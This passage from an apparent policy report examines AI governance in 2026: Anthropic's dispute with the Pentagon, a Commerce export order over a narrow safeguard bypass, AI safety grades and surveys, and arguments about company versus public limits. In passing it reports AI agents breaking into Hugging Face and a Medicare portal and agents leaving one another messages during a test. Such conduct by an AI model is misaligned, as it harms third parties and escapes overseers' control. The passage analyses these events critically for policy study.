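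The refusal probably did less to prevent the uses Anthropic objected to, because by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies that accepted "lawful operational use". Anthropic kept its models out of future uses that crossed its two lines, at least under its own contracts, but it couldn't stop the military from asking another supplier.

### The export order

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order relied on national security export controls and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who work for Anthropic. US export rules generally treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order covered them.

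CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But according to the EIN Presswire press release *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

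Most of what the public knows about the government's reason comes from Anthropic. The company said officials were concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cyber tasks, including finding software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm. A US official confirmed the order existed. Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind, so companies had no precedent for how serious a weakness had to be to prompt such an order.

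The concern was reasonable, because a safeguard that users can get around offers little protection when the model behind it is good at finding flaws. But no developer has a model that resists every attempt, and Anthropic warned that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but OpenAI's later jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra support the warning to some extent, since some requests still got past the model's refusals.

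Anthropic said government officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Ten days before the export order, Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that provided for voluntary testing by the NSA.

The Commerce Department ended the export order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government rules on technology. It had lasted 18 days.

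### What the two cases can support

Anthropic was able to refuse to sell the Pentagon a use it objected to, and it kept its two limits through nine months of pressure. But it had to stop selling a model when the Commerce Department prohibited it, and it complied within hours. On this evidence, a US government can add to a company's limits much more easily than it can remove them.

The evidence comes from one country, one company and one administration that was already hostile to that company. It provides little information about a European developer, whose government may have different powers, or about a smaller American one. The same officials might also have been gentler with a company they liked.

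Government control also brought little external verification. Michael's memo contained no test results, although the Pentagon tests each Claude model before using it. Anthropic said it received no detailed evidence for the export order. An outside body could have examined whether Claude was likely to refuse military work, or how serious the weakness in Fable 5 was. In both cases officials decided first, and the public had to piece together the reasons from company statements and court filings.

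Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits, but he did not carry out the threat. Such an order would have been the hardest test of a company's red lines, and nobody knows whether the courts would have allowed it or whether Anthropic would have obeyed.

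## Independent grades and expert surveys of company safety

Outside groups that assess AI companies depend heavily on what the companies disclose, as the public did during Anthropic's disputes with the US government. They mostly read what a company has published, ask it questions and judge the answers, and they seldom test its claims themselves. The *AI Safety Index*, whose reviewers rejected self-governance in July 2026, largely works this way.

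### How reviewers graded the companies

Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. They organised it under 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

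Most of the evidence was public, including news reports, benchmark results, and the companies' own policies and technical papers. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. Experts gave each company one letter grade in each domain they graded, judging it against an absolute standard and deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them to get a score for each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The table compares the July scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

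| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | No |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | No |
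| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | No |

OpenAI's grade appears to have dropped from C+ to C, though the institute's text still gives it a C+ in one place. Its score fell by only 0.03, from just above the C+ boundary to just below it. One reviewer could have caused that drop. If five reviewers graded a domain and one gave OpenAI a C instead of a B, its overall score would fall by 0.033. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute also added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions.

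The gap between the top three companies and the rest is too large to explain this way. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind document their safety tests and work with outside testers, while several others gave the reviewers little to assess. Still, the best grade any company received for existential safety was a D+.

The reviewers also found gaps that all or most of the companies share. None had run controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause harm, and almost none had let independent experts review its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. A few weeks later, the attack on Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can do serious harm.

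### The new indicator on military use

One of the two new indicators, on military use, covers how far a company supplies or develops AI for armed forces and the policies, transparency and safeguards that govern that work. The institute placed it under current harms, along with safety benchmarks, user privacy and the record of serious incidents.

Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only in Anthropic's case. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including the reported link to the Minab school strike, but credited its firm limits on uses such as domestic surveillance. Anthropic still received a B- for current harms, up from C+ in December and the highest grade in that domain. OpenAI's grade for current harms rose from C- to C over the same period, although it too had taken on classified military work.

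The Index has no separate grade for military use, so it is wrong to say that a company "failed" in that area. xAI received an F for current harms, but the reviewers' main stated complaint was that its Grok model had reportedly generated sexual images of children.

Military use could hardly have changed the overall grades, because it is one of nine indicators in one of six domains. If every indicator in the domain counted equally, it would make up one fifty-fourth of the overall score, and moving from an F to an A+ on military use would add about 0.08 points. Reviewers could give it more weight, but a reader of the Index cannot tell whether they did. Anthropic's C+ is therefore very weak evidence of whether the company handles military customers well.

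### Weaker promises to pause

According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned unilateral pause pledges. In such a pledge, a company promises to stop developing or releasing a model if its safeguards fall short of a stated standard, even if competitors do not stop. This finding drew the most attention.

Anthropic made the clearest change. Its earlier framework committed it to pausing unilaterally. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, promises only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every company adopted that rule, at most one would have to pause at a time, because only one can be well ahead of all its rivals, and none would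 have to pause in a close race.

OpenAI's updated framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. In their published comments, the reviewers wrote least about Meta, saying only that it had backslid too.

The reasons the companies give are mostly about competition. A developer that stops alone may lose its lead to one that takes fewer precautions. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. But they want well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under identical terms that others can verify. None promised to pause first,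 and the proposals leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

Suppose four companies all find that their safeguards are inadequate. If their pledges are unconditional, all four have to stop, and anyone can see which ones don't. But if each pledge depends on what competitors do, all four can continue without breaking a promise, because each can point to the other three. The reviewers similarly complained that a company need not apply its rules strictly when its competitors don't.

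Companies can still pause without a pledge, as OpenAI did with some of its training in August. But OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, whereas a pause pledge is meant to take effect before a model does any harm.

The harshest comment on the subject has also been exaggerated in later accounts. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's summary attributes the comment to "reviewers" and applies it to all four companies, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* attributes it to the panel.

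The grades are milder than the reviewers' comments. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December to B- in July, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-, although both companies had weakened their pledges. Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. Reviewers praised the detail in Anthropic's framework and its provisions for outside review, which presumably outweighed the lost pledge. Because each grade covers a whole framework, it can rise even when a company drops its most demanding promise.

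### Evidence the reviewers could not check

The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It didn't try to grade how well companies protect their models' parameters from theft, because companies rarely publish that information. The Index is therefore an outside assessment based largely on evidence from the companies themselves, and it does not provide the external verification its reviewers call for.

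Because the grades rely on published evidence, they also favor companies that disclose more. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest overall scores, although Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer. Safer companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not respond, and its score fell by nearly half. Some of that fall may reflect missing information rather than worse safety.

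Chinese companies may look worse because they operate under binding state rules and have less need to publish voluntary commitments. The institute gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer, but let them decide how much to allow for the difference.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. The objection is fair for some indicators, but an open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had published neither.

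The institute is an advocate on the issues it grades. It says it publishes the grades to create "reputational pressure" on companies, and Axios notes that it has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, published by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's campaign.

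Several reviewers also have strong public views on AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has given dire warnings about it, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Their views do not make their criticisms wrong, and people who worry about a technology often know it well. But a panel with more sceptics of catastrophic risk might have given higher grades for existential safety, the domain where grades were lowest.

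The reviewers' main conclusion is that credible safety requires external verification and a minimum standard of practice. This is a judgement rather than a result of the scoring. The grades support part of it by showing how little outsiders can confirm, but they do not establish that outside inspectors would do better or who those inspectors should be.

The reviewers received their evidence in early June, before OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed any of the intrusions by their agents. In late August the Future of Life Institute still listed the July edition as the latest. It publishes the Index twice a year and released the last winter edition in December, so newer grades may soon replace these.

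### A survey of national security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked people who work on national security what they thought of advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. IST sent 350 invitations between 30 April and 15 July 2026 and received 111 completed surveys, a response rate of 32 per cent. Of the respondents, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience.

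The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) recruited respondents through professional networks and recommendations, so they are not a representative sample. IST acknowledges that people especially interested in AI risk may be overrepresented. Respondents answered before Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. In IST's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the lead author said she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results.

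Deliberate misuse was the most common worry, with 72 per cent of respondents placing it among the top three threats from AI to US security. On military use, 62 per cent put decisions moving too fast for human command among their top three concerns. The table shows how many respondents would support particular limits.

| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Only people may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
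| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command systems | 89% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The last two resemble the limits that Anthropic refused to give up in its Pentagon contracts. A narrow majority of these practitioners supported each one. Even with a random sample of 111 people, either figure could easily be off by nine percentage points, and this sample was not random. The survey therefore doesn't settle whether most national security professionals support Anthropic's limits, but it suggests that the company's position was not unusual among them.

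IST's most striking result, that 61 per cent of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable, is weaker than it sounds. Only 56 people gave definite answers about both the actual and the acceptable risk, so the 61 per cent is about 34 people, or 31 per cent of everyone who took part. Nine of them chose the same range for both, and the other 25, or 45 per cent of the 56, put the actual risk in a higher range.

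The press release also misstates two results. It says that 93 per cent favoured "mandatory regulations" on AI cyber risks. The question went to 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, and 93 per cent chose some form of standard, but only 26 per cent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Others preferred standards for each sector or a mixture. The release also says that 33 per cent expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33 per cent was the median probability that respondents gave. The middle half of their answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent.

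Some of the survey's results bear on whether to trust AI companies, though it did not grade them. About three-quarters of respondents rated model testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risks, the highest share for any measure. In written answers, some complained that the government cannot test AI systems independently and has to rely on what vendors tell it, though IST does not say how many. If they are right, handing verification to the government would achieve little until it hired people who could do it.

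### Other assessments and what they share

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates AI companies' published safety frameworks on four indicators: how the company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for them. It last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses the same indicators for its own framework grades. SaferAI supplied the evidence for those grades, but the institute's reviewers did their own scoring. Agreement between the two rankings would therefore mainly show that different reviewers judged the same documents similarly.

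The Federation of American Scientists, which advises policymakers on science and security, published *Converging Risks* in 2026. The report treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence, and does not grade companies. AI can increase all three factors at once by giving attackers new abilities, adding opaque systems that can fail, and leaving less time to respond. Because the factors multiply, a 20 per cent increase in each would raise the total risk by about 73 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure the factors so precisely.

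FAS wants government agencies to be able to evaluate claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. For high-risk uses such as military decision support and cyber operations, it recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the system. Those measures could reveal problems that don't appear in a company's published policy, such as the confusion at Central Command over who was checking the data in Maven.

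The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a broader base. More than 100 independent experts wrote the 220-page review, which cites 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). More than 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated members of its advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, said that the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "remains a critical challenge", as quoted in AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report assesses scientific evidence about AI risks and does not rank companies. It came out on 3 February, three weeks before Anthropic's new framework took effect, so it cannot confirm the Index's finding about that change.

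The Index, the IST survey and the FAS report all support stronger testing, and the last two also point to the government's need for expertise of its own. But they are not three independent sources:

- The Future of Life Institute publishes the Index.
- It supported the IST survey and worked with IST as a partner. IST says that supporters do not determine its conclusions.
- It co-hosted the meetings on which FAS based its report.

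A shared sponsor can influence which questions researchers ask and whom they invite, even if it never changes the answers. The IST survey still adds a new perspective because most of its respondents are current or former government staff rather than AI safety researchers. Some of their answers also don't fit the sponsor's message well. When IST asked about the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 38 per cent chose a balanced approach, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed.

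The international report has the most separate origins, but even here two of the Index's seven reviewers belong to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio advises. Such links are unsurprising in a small field and are not evidence of coordination.

Agreement among these assessments is decent evidence that many experts consider current safeguards inadequate. It is much weaker evidence about what any one company does in private, because none of the assessors inspected the companies' internal records. AISI tested the Astra models, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. These groups came closer to external verification because they examined how the models behaved.

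## Arguments for and against relying on company policies

The reviewers who rejected self-governance relied heavily on companies' failure to publish information and on promises that companies had dropped. A company could answer those complaints by publishing more and keeping its promises. There are five further arguments that company policies would fall short even then.

### Competition favours fewer limits

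If an army can choose between suppliers of similar quality and prefers fewer restrictions, a supplier that insists on a limit may lose the contract to one that doesn't, leaving the army without the limit anyway. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar argument about safety frameworks, warning that promises conditional on competitors' behaviour encourage "a collective race to the bottom". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to expect such pressure. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, procurement law specialist Tillipman (2026) quotes him telling staff that "at least one other actor", probably xAI, would offer the government "whatever you want".

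A made-up example shows how this can happen even if every supplier wants the limit. Two suppliers compete for a contract worth 100, and each values keeping a limit in force at 20. If both keep the limit, they split the contract and each gets 50 + 20 = 70. If both drop it, each gets 50. If only one drops it, that supplier wins the whole 100, and the other gets nothing, not even the 20, because the army no longer has to observe the limit.

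| One supplier's payoff | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the limit | 70 | 0 |
| Drops the limit | 100 | 50 |

Each supplier does better by dropping the limit, whatever its rival does. It gets 100 instead of 70 if the rival keeps the limit, and 50 instead of 0 if the rival drops it. Both therefore drop the limit and get 50, though each would get 70 if both kept it. A common rule that neither could break would secure 70 for each.

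Repeated contracts might give suppliers a reason to keep the limit without a common rule. Suppose that if either supplier drops the limit, both drop it on every later contract. The supplier that drops it first then gains 30 now but loses 20 on each later contract. Each supplier does at least as well by keeping the limit if it values the next contract at least 60 per cent as much as the current one. But such an understanding is harder to maintain among many suppliers, and the Pentagon has eight on its classified networks.

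The best reply to the competition argument is that refusal can be profitable. In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) point out that users prefer the best model to a lower-ranked one only about six times in ten, so a company's reputation matters a great deal. They think Anthropic's stand was "quite possibly" worth the contracts it lost. Tillipman writes that a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store.

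Suppose that, in the example, a company earns 60 from other customers if it is the only one to keep the limit. If its rival has dropped the limit, the company now does better by keeping it, because dropping it too would earn only 50. But the rival still does best by dropping the limit and taking the whole contract, so the army still gets a model without the limit. If customers instead gave 60 to every supplier that kept the limit, both companies would keep it. Each would earn 130 rather than 100 if the other kept the limit, and 60 rather than 50 if the other dropped it. A reputation for principle is probably worth most when competitors lack it, so the first case seems more realistic.

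The example also fails if the buyer can build its own system. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the Pentagon used to build critical technologies itself or tightly control their production. If it did so again, two suppliers bound by a common rule would each get 0 instead of 70, and the rule would restrain nobody. A rule binding the Pentagon itself would still work.

### Use the company cannot see

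When a customer uses a company's AI on a classified network or on the customer's own computers, the company may never find out that the customer has broken a contractual limit. Tillipman adds that even if the company did find out, it would often have no timely remedy. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier normally has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards.

Many military AI deals reportedly use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. Under such an agreement, a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. Ending the contract doesn't undo what the customer has already done, and it may not stop the customer from using the product. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

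Technical safeguards are the strongest reply, because they can block a request before anyone acts on the answer. Tillipman accepts that OpenAI's filters may be the most meaningful protection in its agreement, but she asks which should prevail if the filters block something the contract allows. Hegseth's January strategy memo suggests the Pentagon would favor the contract. In it, he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which depends on OpenAI staying ahead of its rivals.

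A refusal trained into the model needs no monitoring, but the military's version of the model may not have it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites an interview in which Anthropic said that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

Trained refusals can also count against a supplier in court. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation partly because the company builds restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A limit that works without company monitoring may therefore give the Pentagon a reason to exclude the supplier.

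### A state can replace, punish or compel a supplier

Even a company that can see everything its customer does has much less power than a government. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that a refusal by Anthropic cannot constrain the US government, which "will simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms a week later, and the Pentagon soon found other suppliers.

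Some military planners would like to make AI models easier to replace. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a supplier's policies, updates or withdrawal could change what a military can decide, and proposes a design that lets the military swap one model for another. This is a sensible precaution, since a supplier might also go bankrupt, but it would make a supplier's refusal matter less.

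According to Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on global problems, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argues that a company building something as powerful as nuclear weapons will rival the state, and that no state will tolerate this. Thompson concludes that Anthropic had to accept a subservient position or expect the government to try to destroy it.

Wiblin replies that this may predict how governments behave but does not justify their behavior. He also doubts that it explains this case. A government that feared private companies with such power would presumably regulate all of them, but this government punished a single company over contract terms and offered its rivals looser terms. Sanders and Schneier add that officials were also inconsistent in threatening both to exclude Anthropic as a security risk and to force it to supply the military.

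The courts offer some protection, but companies can't rely on it, since Anthropic got opposite results in two courts. Refusing can be useful even when it doesn't stop the government. Anthropic's refusal made the terms of military AI a public issue, and the backlash led OpenAI to add its clause on surveillance. But this benefit depends on journalists and the public learning of the dispute, and most contract negotiations stay private.

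The government could routinely compel AI companies to drop their limits without invoking emergency powers. Tillipman reports that by March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had proposed a contract clause forbidding AI systems to refuse work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes planned procurement rules that would require suppliers to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. Under such terms, a company could still refuse to sell to the government, but it could not sell with its own limits attached.

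### Open-weight models

A company's policy covers only its own models, so governments and criminals can avoid it by switching to an open-weight model. Sanders and Schneier say the Pentagon has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, so it would have options even if no big technology company would supply it.

One argument for company policies is that open-weight models lag behind the frontier, so restricting the newest models gives defenders some time. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying broad access to abilities that favour attackers while strengthening their use in defence. Even a short delay can help with software flaws, because a patch still protects users after the delay ends. It helps much less when models are used to rank military targets, because an army can process a list with an older model and people on the ground have no equivalent of a patch.

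The argument also applies to many laws. A government could ban companies from releasing dangerous models openly, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded, and developers in other countries might keep publishing. But unlike a usage policy, the law can punish a person for misusing any model.

### The lack of a public mandate

The last argument against relying on company policies is that companies should not set limits on military use at all, even if the limits would work. It assumes that decisions about military force belong to people who answer to the public, and that company executives don't answer to the public. Rozenshtein compares AI to a fighter jet, arguing that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions it could fly.

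Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, argues that even a term that seems harmless, such as "you cannot target innocent civilians", raises questions about who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Under its terms, Anthropic would have some say in the answers. The Internet Governance Project (2026) says the military objects to such terms because nobody can predict future combat well enough to fix the limits in advance. It also reports that AI-enabled systems in Ukraine engage targets three to four times as often. That is a military advantage, but it doesn't show that the targets were the right ones.

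Wiblin accepts that a government might reasonably prefer a supplier with fewer conditions, but he replies that declining to do a job is different from governing. In a democracy, people can refuse to work on projects they oppose, and the state can hire someone else. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll is evidence against the claim that the public is on the Pentagon's side, but public approval does not make an executive like Amodei accountable, because voters cannot remove him.

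Rozenshtein largely agrees with Wiblin about the right to refuse. He thinks Anthropic is free to keep its limits and the Pentagon is free to find another supplier. He then asks readers to imagine that in 2029, under a different government, a supplier such as xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who admired Anthropic's refusal might find xAI's outrageous. The example is a good test of whether someone believes companies should set limits or just likes the ones Anthropic chose.

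The argument that the public should decide also counts against the Pentagon's position, because a defence secretary negotiating secret contracts isn't a very good substitute for the public. Rozenshtein shares Amodei's worry that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. According to an expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026), procurement cannot fill such gaps in the law.

### The case for company policies

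Companies know more about their models than anyone else. They hold the training records and the logs of hosted use, and they can ban an account or change a filter within hours. Before OpenAI discovered that agents were leaving one another messages during a test, a legislature could not have written rules about it. But acting quickly helps only once a company has noticed a problem, and OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare intrusion.

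A company can also adopt a safety policy before others agree to one. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) examined fifty older ways of controlling powerful organisations, such as referees and second signatures. They found that nearly all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for example, began as an agreement among those being supervised, which legislators later made binding. The researchers want AI companies to begin by publishing who can stop a system, and how long they take to build it compared with how long they take to check it.

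This is encouraging, but many of the paper's examples are mechanisms that lasted, so they can't show how many voluntary rules lapsed before anyone made them binding. The paper calls publication a start and recommends following it with contracts, an independent body and law.

Public rules also have serious weaknesses, and one is that they can be slow. In February 2026, Rozenshtein urged Congress to hurry, but at the end of April Axios reported that Congress had stalled on military AI. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) presents the dispute as a sign of wider gridlock.

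Public rules can also be weaker than company limits. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance covered legal surveillance too, whereas the proposed civilian contract clause would remove such limits. Hegseth's strategy memo says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If officials with that view wrote the public rules, replacing company policies with those rules could loosen the limits.

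Companies may also influence government rules. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a California AI safety bill, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a group that raises money for political campaigns. Such influence is a good reason to distrust rules that the industry helped write, but a weaker reason to prefer company policies, which the industry writes alone.

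The most serious objection is that the state would be regulating military AI that it also uses. An executive branch that wants fewer limits on its armed forces has little reason to impose them, and a company that refuses may be one of the few checks left. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits because they would restrain a less scrupulous successor, but a successor could renegotiate or change supplier, as Hegseth did. The objection also applies less to legislatures and courts, which don't run the armed forces, though they may defer to the people who do.

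These points make a good case for keeping company policies as an extra layer of protection, but they don't show that the policies are enough. Some of the people quoted against relying on companies would agree with much of this.

### Three different proposals

People who say that AI needs outside control may have any of three proposals in mind:

- Outside audit of companies, in which an independent body checks a company's models, tests and records.
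- Legal limits on private misuse, which forbid people and businesses to use AI for crimes such as breaking into computers, or require developers to guard against this.
- Limits on governments' own use, which restrict what armed forces and intelligence agencies may do with any model, whoever built it.

Each proposal leaves gaps that the others might fill. An audit of Anthropic would not have corrected the old database entry that led to the Minab strike, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. The table shows how far each of the five arguments supports each proposal.

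| Argument | Outside audit | Limits on private misuse | Limits on governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Some: a common rule needs checking | Some: sets a shared minimum for safeguards | Strong: binds the buyer, whoever supplies it |
| Hidden use | Little: the company lacks the customer's records | Some: covers private customers who run models themselves | Strong, if inspectors have security clearance |
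| State power | Little | Little | Strong: restricts the state directly |
| Open-weight models | Some, before release | Strong: applies to the user | Strong: applies to any model |
| Public mandate | Little: auditors check rules, not who should write them | Strong | Strong |

All five arguments strongly support limits on governments' own use of AI. They give much weaker support to outside audits, even though the Index reviewers called for external verification. The better case for audits comes from evidence about the companies themselves, such as the intrusions they took weeks or months to notice. The reviewers also wanted "a floor of practice" for companies under competitive pressure, which the competition argument directly supports.

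Given this distinction, someone can consistently want the government to inspect AI companies and want the law to stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance. This also answers a charge of hypocrisy from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, who claimed that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it, because they sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon.

Laws on governments' use of AI could take several forms. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the military has to report. Sanders and Schneier want the law to limit the military activities themselves and to give suppliers stronger protection in procurement. That protection would help a company that refuses unsafe work, but of the two measures, only the limits on military activities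 would bind the government after it found another supplier.

The proposals can also conflict. If the defence department controlled the auditors, it could use a bad report to punish a supplier that refused its terms, so auditors need to be independent of the military as well as the company. They also need some power to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders checking most AI companies today can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. They would also apply this test, whether outsiders can stop the organisation, to those that use AI. Someone outside the military's chain of command would then need the power to halt a targeting system, and few governments are likely to agree to that readily, especially during a war.

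## What laws and international agreements cover

The law limits governments' own use of AI the least, although the arguments for limits are strongest there. Countries have punished computer break-ins for decades, and the EU and several American states now also regulate the companies whose AI models can help with them. Hardly any law deals specifically with how armies may use such models.

The table compares four cases: a criminal who uses a model in an attack, a company's own agent that breaks into someone's systems, military use by the company's home country, and military use by another country. A dash means the instrument does not cover the case.

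| Instrument | Status and enforcer | Criminal misuse | Company's own agent | Home military | Foreign military |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US computer crime law | Binding; Justice Department | Punishes the attacker | Doubtful without intent | Exempts authorised intelligence work | Applies, but arrests are rare |
| EU AI Act | Binding; European Commission | Developer must reduce the risk | Developer must report serious incidents | Exempt | Exempt |
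| California's SB 53 | Binding; state attorney general | Developer must follow its own safety plan | Developer must report some incidents | Exempts lawful federal activity | – |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Binding, New York's from January 2027; state authorities | Safety duties for developers | Safety duties for developers | – | – |
| White House accord | Voluntary; no enforcer | Companies promise controls and audits | Companies promise to work to prevent it | – | – |
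| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon; the Pentagon | – | – | Autonomous weapons only | – |
| US export controls | Binding; Commerce Department | – | – | – | Can cut off access |
| Humanitarian law | Binding on states; mainly their own courts | – | – | All attacks in armed conflict | All attacks in armed conflict |
| UN cyber norms | Voluntary; no enforcer | States should not knowingly shelter attackers | Little | Some limits on state hacking | Some limits on state hacking |
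| REAIM declarations | Voluntary; no enforcer | – | – | General principles | General principles |

### Criminal law and intent

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to enter a computer intentionally without authorisation, whether or not the attacker uses an AI model. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore repeat a rule that prosecutors can already enforce when they ban customers from breaking into other people's systems. The law exempts lawfully authorised work by US intelligence agencies. About 80 countries have agreed to pass similar laws under the Budapest Convention of 2001, but Russia and China have not joined, so hackers working for either state face little risk of prosecution at home.

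The word "intentionally" makes the law hard to apply when an AI agent breaks in by itself. OpenAI gave its agents the tools and the task, but there is no sign that anyone at the company wanted them to attack Hugging Face or the Australian Medicare portal, so a prosecutor would have trouble showing that anyone intended the attacks. The victims could sue for negligence instead, though the law is unsettled on how careful a developer has to be.

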